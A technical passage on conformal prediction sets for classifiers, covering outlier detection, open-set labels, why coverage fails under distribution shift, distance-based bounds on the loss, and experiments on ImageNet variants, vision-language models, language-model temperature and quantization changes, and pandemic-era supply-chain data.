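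The density within one class does not use what distinguishes it from the others. Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, addressed this with BCOPS, short for balanced and conformal optimized prediction sets. It requires a batch of unlabelled test inputs and works as follows:

1. For each class, train a classifier to separate labelled cases of that class from the test inputs.
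2. Use held-out cases of the class to set a threshold that at least a share 1 − α of them reach.
3. Include the label in a test input's set if the input's score reaches the threshold. If no label qualifies, treat the input as an outlier.

If the test batch contains outliers, the classifiers in step 1 can learn how the outliers differ from the known classes. Coverage for each known class remains at least 1 − α even if class frequencies change, as long as the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same.

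Guan and Tibshirani compared three methods on simulated data with ten features. The two known classes differed in the first feature, while the outliers differed from both in the second. One of the methods used the ratio of a class's density to the overall density in the training data. This ranks inputs by p(y|x), so it is equivalent to LAC with a threshold for each class. At 95% coverage, the results were:

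| Method | Outliers with an empty set | Known cases with only the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Density within each class | 46% | 57% |
| Equivalent of class-specific LAC | 20% | 94% |
| BCOPS | 84% | 95% |

The LAC equivalent missed most outliers because the second feature does not help tell the known classes apart. This does not always happen with real data. When Guan and Tibshirani trained on the digits 0 to 5 and tested on all ten, the LAC equivalent detected unseen digits better than the density method. BCOPS detected them best but was slightly less precise on the known digits.

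In a test of BCOPS on computer network traffic, about 3.5% of the test cases were attacks of types absent from the training data. An ordinary random forest classified more than half of these attacks as normal traffic. At an error level of 0.05%, BCOPS gave 97.3% of them an empty set and covered about 99.94% of known traffic, so at least 98% of the empty sets came from new attacks. An empty set was a reliable warning here because BCOPS is designed to detect outliers and the low error level allowed very few empty sets among known cases.

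A new label can also appear without distribution shift. In a survey of species, for example, the next specimen may belong to a rare species that the sample missed. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, show that coverage cannot exceed one minus the probability of a new label, because a set of known labels can't contain a new one. They add a "joker" to the set when they cannot rule out a new label. Their simplest test calculates (M₁ + 1)/(n + 1), where M₁ is the number of labels that occur exactly once among n labelled cases. With 49 such labels among 999 cases, this is 5%. More powerful versions also use the input. Unlike an empty set, a set with the joker counts as correct if the label is new, so the method can guarantee coverage for exchangeable data even when the list of classes is incomplete.

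## Why the guarantee fails when the test distribution changes

The rank argument fails at its third step if the calibration cases come from a distribution P and the new cases come from a different distribution Q. The new case's true-class score is then no longer equally likely to take each of the n + 1 ranks, so the error rate can be far above or far below the one the user intended.

For a given threshold t̂, coverage on the new cases is

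Q(p̂(Y|X) ≥ t̂),

the probability under Q that the true-class score reaches a threshold that depends only on cases from P. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) defines the coverage gap at a given error level as the difference between this probability and the same probability under P. Calibration keeps the probability under P close to 1 − α. It places no limit on the probability under Q, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

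The procedure does not adjust to the change, because the user computes t̂ once, from old labels, and the classifier afterwards receives only inputs. More calibration data from P does not help, because it brings t̂ closer to the α quantile of the true-class scores under P, which is the wrong quantile for Q. With 1,000 calibration cases, coverage under P varies by about one percentage point from sample to sample, whereas a shift can easily lower coverage by ten points in every sample.

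### Three kinds of shift

In the example with three inputs, the loss of coverage depends on what changes in the distribution. At a threshold of 0.30, the sets are {a}, {a, b} and {a, b}, with coverages of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.75, and the total coverage is 0.85. The classifier's probabilities are the true ones under P, so any loss of coverage described below comes from the shift and not from poor estimates.

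In a covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but the label probabilities for each input stay the same. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of demographic change, where some groups become more common but the relation between a person's features and the label does not change. If only input 3 occurs, coverage falls to 75%, because the threshold of 0.30 gave 85% coverage for a mixture in which two thirds of the inputs were easier. If input 3 disappears instead, coverage rises to 90%.

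Coverage under a covariate shift is a weighted average of the coverages for individual inputs, so here it must lie between 0.75 and 0.90. A classifier with 85% coverage for every input would therefore keep 85% under any covariate shift, as Angelopoulos and colleagues point out. For continuous inputs, however, the impossibility result for input-conditional coverage also rules out a guarantee that holds under every covariate shift.

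In a label shift, the class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. During an epidemic, for example, a disease becomes more common while its symptoms do not change. In the running example, the sets cover 100% of class a, 89% of class b and none of class c. Class c makes up only 12% of cases under P, so its poor coverage has little effect on the total. If the three classes become equally frequent, coverage drops to their average, 0.63. Other label shifts can produce any coverage from 0, when all cases belong to class c, to 1, when they all belong to class a.

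A label shift also makes the classifier's probabilities outdated. When the classes become equally frequent, the probability of c for input 3 rises from 0.25 to 0.49, making c the most probable label. The classifier still estimates 0.25 and leaves c out of the prediction set.

In a concept shift, the label probabilities change for at least some inputs. A slanted line with a long upstroke is usually a 7 on an American envelope but may be a 1 on a German one. Suppose a and c swap probabilities for input 3, so that a now has 0.25 and c has 0.40. The set {a, b} then covers only 60% of cases with that input, and total coverage is 0.80. {a, b} is no longer the best two-label set for that input, because {b, c} would cover 75%. But a concept shift can also raise coverage. If the probability of a for input 3 instead rises to 0.60 and that of c falls to 0.05, total coverage is 0.92.

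| Change | Coverage | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 1.67 |
| Only input 3 occurs | 0.75 | 2.00 |
| Classes become equally frequent | 0.63 | 1.79 |
| a and c swap probabilities for input 3 | 0.80 | 1.67 |

Real shifts often combine these changes, and a user usually can't tell in advance whether coverage will rise or fall. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* with predictions of a number whose random variation changes over time. The old intervals become too narrow if the variation grows, which lowers coverage, and wider than necessary if it shrinks.

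### Coverage can fall while sets get smaller

Coverage can fall without the sets getting larger, so set size is not a reliable warning of a shift in distribution. A classifier that is less sure of its labels includes more of them, and ambiguity rose in two of the three shifts in the example above, but in the swap it stayed at 1.67 while coverage fell.

It can also move in the wrong direction. In the earlier example, the left class has a normal distribution centred at −1 and the right class has one centred at 1. If the classes are instead equally likely, the optimal threshold for 90% coverage is 0.363. The classifier then returns both labels for inputs between −0.28 and 0.28 and a single label everywhere else, which gives an ambiguity of 1.136.

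Now suppose that a faulty instrument moves every reading to the left, while the classifier and its threshold stay as they were.

| Move to the left | Coverage, left class | Coverage, right class | Total coverage | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1.136 |
| 1 | 99% | 61% | 80% | 1.127 |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 24% | 62% | 1.070 |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 4% | 52% | 1.016 |

Total coverage falls by 38 percentage points, and the sets become slightly smaller at every step. The fault moves cases from the right-hand class through the region where the classifier returns both labels and into the region where it confidently returns only the left-hand label, which is wrong for these cases. Someone who monitored only the average set size would conclude that the readings had become a little easier to classify.

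The ranks of the new scores among the calibration scores show the same pattern. Without shift, each tenth of the calibration scores contains about a tenth of the new scores. After a shift of 1, a fifth of the new scores fall in the lowest tenth and another fifth in the highest tenth. Any average over all cases hides the losses in confidence on the right class, because gains on the left class offset them.

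### What unlabelled inputs cannot show

Comparing the new inputs with the old ones can show that the distribution has changed, but not how the change has affected coverage. In the example with the faulty instrument, the comparison would soon reveal a problem, because the average reading moves from 0 to −1. But the same distribution of inputs could also come from a change in the population, with each reading keeping its old class probabilities. Coverage would then be 91%, compared with 80% under the faulty instrument, because many of the new readings lie far to the left, where the old probabilities make cases easy to classify.

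The difference is even larger in the example with three inputs. When the classes become equally frequent, the inputs occur with frequencies of 21%, 33% and 46%. A user who sees these frequencies and assumes a covariate shift would calculate a coverage of 0.83, but the true coverage is 0.63. A user who knows only that the shift is either a covariate shift or a label shift cannot tell from the input frequencies which figure is correct.

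*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, if the classifier can be any function of the input, its accuracy on the new distribution is identifiable only when the old labelled distribution, the new input distribution and the user's assumptions about the shift together determine the new label probabilities p(y|x). So no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. The same reasoning applies to coverage, which is also an average over the unknown label probabilities.

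If we know only the test inputs and make no assumptions, coverage can be anywhere from the share of prediction sets that contain every label to the share that are not empty. A set with every label always contains the true one and an empty set never does, but the true label may always be inside or always outside any other set. The range is 13% to 100% for the instrument that moves readings by 1, and 0% to 100% in the example with three inputs.

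The swap of a and c is the hardest case to detect because the inputs do not change. No test on unlabelled inputs can distinguish it from no shift, however large the sample. Unlabelled inputs can provide evidence that the data have changed, but they can't show that coverage is still at its target level.

A different way of building sets from the same data does not remove the problem. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove this for class-specific coverage. Their argument compares two possible new distributions with identical inputs. For digits, it might run as follows:

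1. Some of the new images are ordinary 7s, which have high estimated probabilities for 7. Another group of images has an unusual shape and low estimated probabilities for 7.
2. In one possible world, none of the unusual images is a 7. In the other, many of them are.
3. To cover 7s in the second world, a classifier has to include 7 in the sets for many of the unusual images.
4. The inputs are the same in both worlds, so a method without new labels treats them alike. It must include 7 just as often in the first world, where the extra labels serve no purpose.

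Any method that covers every class in both worlds therefore returns larger sets than necessary in the first. This holds even for randomised methods and with unlimited unlabelled inputs. A classifier can always guarantee coverage by returning every label, but without new labels or an assumption about the shift, it cannot also guarantee that its sets are no larger than necessary. Han and colleagues stress that their result does not rule out guarantees under a pure covariate shift, a pure label shift or a limit on how far the distributions differ, because each of these assumptions excludes some of the possible worlds.

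### Bounds on the loss

If P and Q are similar, coverage under the two should be similar as well. The total variation distance makes this precise. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event:

d_TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

For a fixed threshold, "the set misses the true label" is one such event, so its probability differs by at most d_TV(P, Q). Averaging over calibration samples gives

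coverage under Q ≥ 1 − α − d_TV(P, Q).

Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, give a similar short proof. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) applies the same bound to predictors whose use changes the data they later receive. The distance is then between the data that arise under the old predictor and the data that arise under the new one.

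When the faulty instrument moves readings by 1, the total variation distance is 0.383, but coverage falls by only 0.10. The bound has to allow for the event whose probability changes most, and a missed label is usually not that event. The bound is exact in the swap of a and c, where the distance and the loss of coverage are both 0.05. No better bound is possible from this distance alone, because the change to Q could always consist of moving probability from covered cases to missed ones.

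The bound improves if we compare the distributions of scores instead of whole cases. The procedure uses a labelled case only through its true-class score, so differences that don't change the scores can't affect coverage. Suppose all old envelopes were white, all new ones are blue, and the classifier converts images to grey, which removes the difference. The total variation distance between the old and new image distributions is 1, its largest possible value, yet coverage is unchanged. For the faulty instrument, the distance between the two score distributions is 0.207, about half the distance between the distributions of whole cases.

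A further improvement comes from the form of the event. The set misses the true label when the score falls below a threshold, so other events do not matter. The relevant distance is then the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution functions:

d_KS = max over t of |P(S ≤ t) − Q(S ≤ t)|, where S = p̂(Y|X).

Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026) prove in *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* that coverage under Q is at least 1 − α − d_KS if the scores are independent and continuous and all the calibration scores come from one distribution. For the instrument that moves readings by 1, d_KS is 0.103 and the actual loss of coverage is 0.100.

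The total variation and Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances can differ greatly. If a new version of the software rounds each probability to three decimals, the total variation distance between the old scores and the new ones is 1, because a continuous score almost never equals a rounded one. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance stays close to zero, and so does the change in coverage. Paul and Kuchibhotla make the same point with an example in which the calibration scores lie on a fixed, evenly spaced grid and the new score can be any number between 0 and 1.

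A third bound uses the ratio between probabilities under Q and P instead of their difference. If no combination of input and label is more than B times as likely under Q as under P, the error rate under Q is at most B times the error rate under P, and on average at most Bα. With a 90% coverage target, B = 2 guarantees at least 80% coverage on average. At B = 10, which is 1/α, the bound allows an error rate of 100%.

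None of the three bounds is best for every shift. The table compares them with the actual loss of coverage in the examples. The ratio bound on this loss is (B − 1) times the old error rate.

| Shift | Actual loss | Total variation, whole cases | Kolmogorov–Smirnov, scores | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only input 3 occurs | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Classes become equally frequent | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
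| a and c swap for input 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Readings move by 1 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.10 | none |
| Readings move by 2 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.28 | none |

When only input 3 occurs, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound is loose because the largest gap between the score distributions is at a threshold of 0.60, far from the threshold of 0.30 in use. The ratio gives no bound for the faulty instrument because readings far to the left can be arbitrarily more likely under Q than under P.

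### The coverage-gap theorem

The bounds so far assume that all calibration cases come from one distribution and that the new case is independent of them. Data often change more gradually. Handwriting may drift over the years, so the next envelope resembles recent ones more than old ones. Neighbouring cases may also depend on each other. Barber and colleagues prove a bound that holds for any joint distribution of the n + 1 cases.

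Let S be the list of all n + 1 true-class scores, with the new case last, and let Sⁱ be the same list after the new case and calibration case i have swapped places. Then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − [d_TV(S, S¹) + … + d_TV(S, Sⁿ)] / (n + 1).

Each distance measures how much the distribution changes when case i from the calibration data is swapped with the new case. If the data are exchangeable, a swap doesn't change the distribution, so all the distances are zero and the original guarantee holds.

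The proof repairs the step that fails in the rank argument. As before, we assume that no two scores are equal.

1. Call a position in the list strange if its score is among the k lowest. There are k strange positions, and k is at most α(n + 1).
2. The set misses the true label exactly when the last position is strange.
3. Under exchangeability, the last position is as likely to be strange as position i. In general, a strange score in the last position of S becomes a strange score in position i of Sⁱ. The probability of an error therefore exceeds the probability that position i of S is strange by at most d_TV(S, Sⁱ).
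4. Averaging over all n + 1 positions gives an error probability of at most k/(n + 1) plus the average distance.

Without ties, coverage is less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) plus the same average distance, so a small departure from exchangeability can't make coverage much too high either.

For independent cases, each of these distances is at most twice the total variation distance between case i and the new case. This makes the theorem weaker than the direct bounds when the data change only once, between calibration and testing. For the instrument that moves readings by 1, the factor of two raises the bound on the loss from 0.38 to as much as 0.77 (a sharper version of the inequality gives 0.62). Its advantage is that it covers situations to which the direct bounds do not apply:

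- Suppose the cases drift slowly, and the distance from the new case grows by at most 0.0001 with each step into the past. With 1,000 calibration cases, the loss of coverage is at most 0.10.
- Suppose 50 of 999 independent calibration cases come from an old distribution and the rest from the same distribution as the new case. The loss is at most 50/1,000, or 0.05, no matter how different the old cases are.

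Coverage can stay close to its target even when the data as a whole are far from exchangeable. In an example from Barber and colleagues, the labels are 0 or 1, and the probability of a 1 alternates between slightly above and slightly below one half. With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the loss of coverage is at most 0.04, although in a long enough sequence, comparing the odd and even positions would reveal that the order matters. The theorem requires only that swapping one calibration case with the new case be hard to detect, and such a swap changes very little here.

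The theorem also allows the user to give some calibration cases, such as recent ones, more weight than others. Barber and colleagues developed it mainly to correct for drift.

### How far mild shift is harmless

These results support a common defence of conformal prediction, that a mild shift reduces coverage only slightly. If the total variation distance is 0.01, a 90% target still guarantees 89% coverage. Barber and colleagues suggest that this robustness helps explain why the standard methods work well on real data that are not exactly exchangeable. The defence is mathematically correct and requires no assumption about the kind of shift.

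Bounds on the loss of coverage help a user only if the user knows that the shift is mild, and the distances in these bounds are hard to estimate. Correia and Louizos note that estimating the total variation distance between P and Q is impractical without their densities, which nobody has for photographs or scanned envelopes. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between scores is much easier to estimate because each score is a single number, but computing the true class's score requires the true label. Someone with enough labelled cases from Q to estimate this distance could use them to measure coverage directly, which is more informative than a bound.

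Correia and Louizos also derive bounds that need no new labels. These bounds rely on the true label's score lying between the lowest and highest scores of any label for that input. This range is wide when the classifier is confident. They acknowledge that the bounds may be loose without knowledge of the shift.

Paul and Kuchibhotla call the practical use of such bounds in conformal prediction "debatable", even though they prove some of the sharpest ones. In other applications, such as resampling methods, the corresponding distance shrinks as the user collects more data, so the error eventually disappears. Under distribution shift, the distance is a fixed difference between two populations, so collecting more calibration data does not reduce it.

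A small distance can also be large compared with the error level α. For a dangerous disease, a user might choose α = 0.001. A total variation distance of 0.01 then allows an error rate of 1.1%, eleven times the target. The ratio bound is more useful here, since B = 1.5 allows only 0.15%. Barber and colleagues raise the same concern about bounds that add a fixed amount to the error rate, and offer a multiplicative bound under stricter assumptions about how the data depart from exchangeability.

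A shift that looks mild can still lower coverage substantially. The new inputs may look exactly like the old ones while the label probabilities change, as in the swap of a and c. That swap lowered coverage by only 0.05, but if c became the only possible label for input 3, coverage would fall from 0.85 to 0.60 with no visible change in the inputs. Conversely, blue envelopes look very different from white ones, but switching to them may not lower coverage at all.

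Knowing how the data arise can justify a bound that the data alone cannot. A post office that calibrates on last month's envelopes from the same sorting office has good reason to expect a small distance, but it has no such reason if it has just taken over another country's mail. Barber and colleagues state that when the new distribution has no resemblance to the old one, neither their theorem nor any other method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

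## How far coverage falls in experiments

The bounds on lost coverage depend on distances that a user can rarely estimate, but researchers who have labels from both distributions can measure the loss directly. They usually set a threshold for 90% coverage on one dataset, apply the same threshold to another, and count how often the prediction sets contain the true label. In these tests, coverage has fallen by 0.1 to 87 percentage points.

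### New photographs, drawings and corrupted images

In 2023, Kasa and Taylor ran an early large test of this kind on ImageNet classifiers. They set the threshold on half of the 50,000 validation images, averaged the results over ten random splits and tested on three other collections:

- ImageNetV2 contains 10,000 new photographs, which its makers collected in the same way as the originals in order to match them as closely as possible.
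- ImageNet-R contains 30,000 drawings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 of the classes.
- ImageNet-A contains 7,500 natural photographs from 200 classes that people can recognise but a ResNet-50 network misclassifies.

The table shows coverage and the average number of labels for ViT-B, the most accurate of the six networks. APS adds labels until their summed probability reaches a cut-off, and RAPS also penalises large sets.

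| Test images | LAC | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.900; 1.19 | 0.900; 4.64 | 0.899; 1.54 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.805; 1.22 | 0.877; 9.10 | 0.843; 1.89 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.581; 0.95 | 0.836; 27.47 | 0.679; 3.20 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.486; 1.20 | 0.803; 16.39 | 0.636; 3.13 |

The ImageNetV2 result is perhaps the most worrying, because the dataset's makers were trying to avoid a shift. LAC's error rate still nearly doubled, from 10% to 19.5%. With samples of this size, chance would move the measured coverage by only about 0.4 percentage points. Using a more accurate network did not help, as coverage was between 0.805 and 0.815 for all six networks, although their accuracy ranged from 63% to 74%.

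ResNet-50 had a LAC coverage of only 0.029 on ImageNet-A, with about three labels per set. This figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the dataset's creators chose images that a ResNet-50 misclassifies. They did not use ViT-B to choose the images, so its coverage of 0.486 is more informative.

On ImageNet-R, ViT-B's sets contained 0.95 labels on average, so at least 5% of them were empty, and more if any contained several labels. LAC's coverage was 58.1%, barely higher than the 56.8% accuracy of the network's single best guess.

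Under distribution shift, sets grew for LAC with the ResNets and for APS with five of the six networks. This matches Kasa and Taylor's conclusion that sets grow under shift, but LAC's sets for ViT-B hardly grew on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A and shrank on ImageNet-R. Someone who monitored only the average size of the ViT-B sets would have missed a loss of 32 percentage points in coverage.

Kasa and Taylor also tested artificially corrupted copies of the validation images at five levels of severity. LAC's coverage with ViT-B was:

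| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.877 | 0.872 | 0.863 | 0.846 | 0.822 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.848 | 0.821 | 0.771 | 0.683 | 0.523 |
| Motion blur | 0.852 | 0.819 | 0.747 | 0.632 | 0.542 |
| Contrast | 0.853 | 0.838 | 0.801 | 0.637 | 0.280 |

Even the mildest level lowered coverage by two to five percentage points. Stronger changes in brightness reduced it little further, but the strongest change in contrast reduced it to 0.28, and to only 0.07 with ResNet-50.

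A stricter target makes errors rarer, but shift still raises the error rate above the target. At a 99% target, a ResNet-50 covered 97% of ImageNetV2, so its error rate was three times the intended 1%, even though its sets contained 51 labels on average. Kasa and Taylor also tried conformal training, which teaches the network itself to produce small sets. The average set size fell to 47 labels, and coverage stayed at 97%.

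### Why APS loses less coverage

APS lost much less coverage than LAC in these tests because it returned many more labels. Suppose LAC has a threshold of 0.30 and APS a cut-off of 0.90. For a clear photograph, a network might give 0.80 to one label and 0.05 to each of four others. LAC then returns one label and APS returns three. For an unfamiliar drawing, the network might give 0.05 to each of twenty labels. No label reaches LAC's threshold, so LAC returns none, while APS returns eighteen.

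This helps only if the network becomes less confident on unfamiliar inputs. It also makes the comparison uneven, because on ImageNet-R, APS had 25 percentage points more coverage than LAC but returned 29 times as many labels. Kasa and Taylor did not match the average set sizes, so their figures do not show how well LAC would do with a threshold low enough to return 27 labels on average.

In *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) compared 17 foundation models, a newer kind of large network trained on broad collections of images and then adapted to particular tasks. To test coverage under shift, they fitted a final layer and calibrated on ImageNet, then tested on four variants, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. APS kept its coverage at or near the target but produced much larger sets on the harder variants.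 RAPS behaved much like LAC, and its coverage fell well below the target for several models. Coverage was lowest for VICReg, a family of convolutional networks, and fell less for networks based on transformers.

They conclude that APS is the most robust of the three methods, but a later study found larger losses. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested CLIP and two related vision-language models, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. The models were "zero-shot", meaning that they compared each image with text descriptions of the classes and had no training on labelled ImageNet images. On ImageNet-A, APS's coverage was 82% with CLIP, 74% with SigLIP and 65% with OpenCLIP. On ImageNet-R, however, its coverage was 88% to 91%, so APS can be nearly unaffected by one shift even if it fails badly under another.

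Averaged over the three models and four shifted collections, their results were:

| Score | Coverage | Average labels |
|---|---|---|
| LAC | 0.698 | 1.99 |
| RAPS | 0.818 | 4.32 |
| APS | 0.842 | 9.57 |

RAPS came close to APS's coverage here with fewer than half as many labels, whereas in the work of Fillioux and colleagues it resembled LAC. The studies probably disagree partly because their penalties differed in strength. Sharma and Dutta added 0.01 to the score for each further rank, while Kasa and Taylor added 0.1 for their transformers. The larger penalty keeps sets short even when the network is unsure. A user who chooses the penalty to get short sets on familiar images therefore also limits how far the sets can grow on unfamiliar ones.

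Larger models did not always improve coverage. With SigLIP, APS coverage on ImageNet-A rose from 0.74 for the smallest version to 0.88 for the largest. On ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings, it stayed between 0.85 and 0.87 at every size, although accuracy rose considerably.

### Classes with almost no coverage

ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 drawings for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, enough to measure coverage class by class. With thresholds set on ordinary photographs, APS covered about 86% of the drawings with each of the three vision-language models, only four points below the target. However, coverage of the worst class was about zero.

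With 1,000 classes, some would show low coverage by chance alone. Sharma and Dutta therefore simulated a classifier whose true coverage is 90% in every class. Its worst class fell below 70% in only 2.5% of simulations. On the drawings, between 10% and 12% of classes fell below 70%, which chance cannot explain.

The shift only partly explains the low worst-class coverage, because APS coverage of the worst class was already about 20% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. With CLIP, worst-class coverage was 18% on photographs of 196 types of car, even though total coverage was 90% and there was no shift. The drawings made this existing weakness worse and changed which classes it affected.

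A user cannot tell from the old data which classes are at risk of low coverage. The classes with low coverage were mostly those whose drawings the model classified badly, with a rank correlation of about 0.7 between coverage and accuracy on the drawings. The correlation with accuracy on the original photographs was only 0.14 for CLIP. Sharma and Dutta also tried the model's confidence and coverage on the photographs as predictors, with similarly poor results.

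They then tested several possible repairs. One of them, Conf-OT, was designed for zero-shot models by Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz. It takes the calibration images and a batch of unlabelled new images together, and adjusts their scores so that the classes receive shares of the total probability that match their frequencies in the calibration data. The results for CLIP with APS were:

| Method | Data from the drawings | Total coverage | Worst class | Average labels |
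|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | None | 0.862 | 0.00 | 26.7 |
| A threshold for each class, from photographs | None | 0.873 | 0.00 | 45.3 |
| A threshold for each group of similar classes | None | 0.830 | 0.00 | 29.6 |
| Conf-OT | Unlabelled images | 0.898 | 0.00 | 27.9 |
| A threshold for each class, from drawings | Labelled images | 0.911 | 0.75 | 39.2 |

Conf-OT restored total coverage almost completely but added about one label per image to the prediction sets. It also roughly halved the average shortfall across classes but did not help the class with the lowest coverage. Sharma and Dutta had written their own version of the method, so they repeated the test using the original Conf-OT code for its central step and again found a worst-class coverage of zero.

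Class thresholds set on photographs failed because they were only weakly related to the thresholds that the drawings required. About 55% of classes needed a looser threshold for the drawings than for the photographs. Using the model's own guesses as labels for the drawings was worse than doing nothing. Total coverage fell to between 61% and 71%, because the guesses are wrong most often in the classes that most need a correction. Only true labels for the drawings raised the worst class's coverage, to 75%. In the simulation above, chance alone produces about the same worst-class coverage even when every class has a true coverage of 90%.

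Setting a much stricter coverage target is impractical. At a 99.9% target, CLIP's sets averaged 453 labels, and coverage for its worst class still reached only 31%. A user could instead keep only the sets with at most five labels and pass the other images to a person. This kept 47% of the drawings with 88% coverage for CLIP, and 74% with 90% coverage for SigLIP. These coverage rates were measured in the experiments and are not guaranteed.

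### The same model at a different temperature

Coverage can also fall when the inputs, the labels and the trained model all stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only temperature and quantization, two settings that operators often adjust after training. Temperature is the number that divides a model's raw scores before they become probabilities. Quantization stores the model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory.

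They tested eight small language models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters for most of them, on four tasks with a fixed list of possible answers. Three number formats and four temperatures gave twelve settings. In the main test, the models ran in a 4-bit format at a temperature of 0.5, and the LAC threshold came either from that setting or from one of the other eleven. Coverage, averaged over the eight models, was:

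| Task | Threshold from the same setting | Average over the other settings | Worst other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBPedia-14 (topics of encyclopaedia entries) | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |
| MobileActions (commands for a phone) | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.882 |

On MMLU-Pro, the lowest coverage for a single model was 0.443. The average set also shrank, from 7.1 answers with the right threshold to 4.0 with thresholds from other settings. On MobileActions, coverage fell by less than half a percentage point on average.

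An example with two possible answers shows how temperature causes the loss. Suppose the raw score of the true answer is 2 below that of the false one. At temperature T, the probability of the true answer is 1/(1 + e^(2/T)):

| Temperature | Probability of the true answer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 |

A threshold of 0.20 set at temperature 2 includes the true answer, but the same threshold excludes it when the temperature is lowered to 0.5, even though the raw scores are identical. Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the highest-scoring answer, so it hurts coverage most on difficult questions, where the true answer often doesn't have the highest score.

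On easy tasks, raising the temperature can be more harmful. If the true answer leads by 2, its probability is 0.98 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.73 at 2. A threshold of 0.90 set at the lower temperature then gives an empty set at the higher one. Something similar seems to have happened to Qwen2.5-7B on DBPedia-14. Doula and Mühlhäuser averaged its results over all four temperatures in the 4-bit format and found a coverage of only 0.22 with the worst choice of threshold. Its sets contained 0.22 labels on average, so at least 78% of them were empty. The stability of easy tasks in the table above therefore holds only at low temperatures.

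Changing the temperature does little damage if the user recalibrates afterward. With two labels, a new temperature does not change the order in which LAC would include the input–label pairs, so recalibration gives exactly the same sets. With more labels, the sets are nearly the same. On MMLU-Pro, matched thresholds gave an average of 7.1 answers both at a temperature of 0.5 and across all four temperatures. Fillioux and colleagues found that raising the temperature of an image model from 1 to 1.1 left its average LAC set at 1.36 labels, while its average APS set grew from 7.5 labels to 10.5.

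Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that temperature and quantization can each reduce coverage on its own. The averages support this more clearly for temperature. Even when the models ran at a fixed temperature, the thresholds came from several temperatures, so the averages do not isolate the effect of quantization.

One proposal for users who don't know which setting will apply is to calibrate separately in each setting and use the loosest threshold. Every set then contains all the labels that the threshold for the actual setting would have included, so coverage is at least 90% in each of the twelve settings. The guarantee does not extend to settings left out of the calibration, such as a temperature of 0.3.

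How much the loosest threshold enlarges the answer sets depends on the setting in which the model runs. On MMLU-Pro in the 4-bit format at a temperature of 0.5, it gave 92% coverage with 7.5 answers per set, compared with 7.1 for the matched threshold. The difference is small because that setting needs a loose threshold anyway. Averaged over all four temperatures, coverage rose to 98% and set size to 8.9 answers, while a set with every option contains about 9.5. Such sets rule out almost nothing, so a user who can find out the current setting should recalibrate for it instead.

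### One shift, eight different outcomes

The same shift can reduce coverage much more on some tasks than on others. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight classification tasks from one set of supply-chain records before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lee trained gradient-boosted decision trees on records from before February 2020, calibrated APS on records from February to July 2020 and tested on later ones. The table gives averages over 50 training runs at a 90% coverage target. Lee measured coverage before the shift on February-to-July records held out from calibration.

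| What the model predicts | Classes | Coverage before | Coverage after | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 |
| Delivery terms, per item | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% | 11.3 |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 |
| Delivery terms, per order | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 |
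| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 |

Coverage for the sales group was below target even before the main shift. Lee attributes this to the large number of classes, but the guarantee for total coverage does not depend on that number. A more likely reason is that Lee split the February-to-July records by date, so the calibration cases were older than the cases used to check coverage.

In the three tasks where coverage fell most, the prediction sets also became smaller. For shipping condition and sales group, the most important feature was the sales document number. Hardly any of these numbers occurred in both the training and the test period, so the trees were relying on values absent from the training data. For sales office, the most important feature was the sales organisation, and most of its values occurred in both periods.

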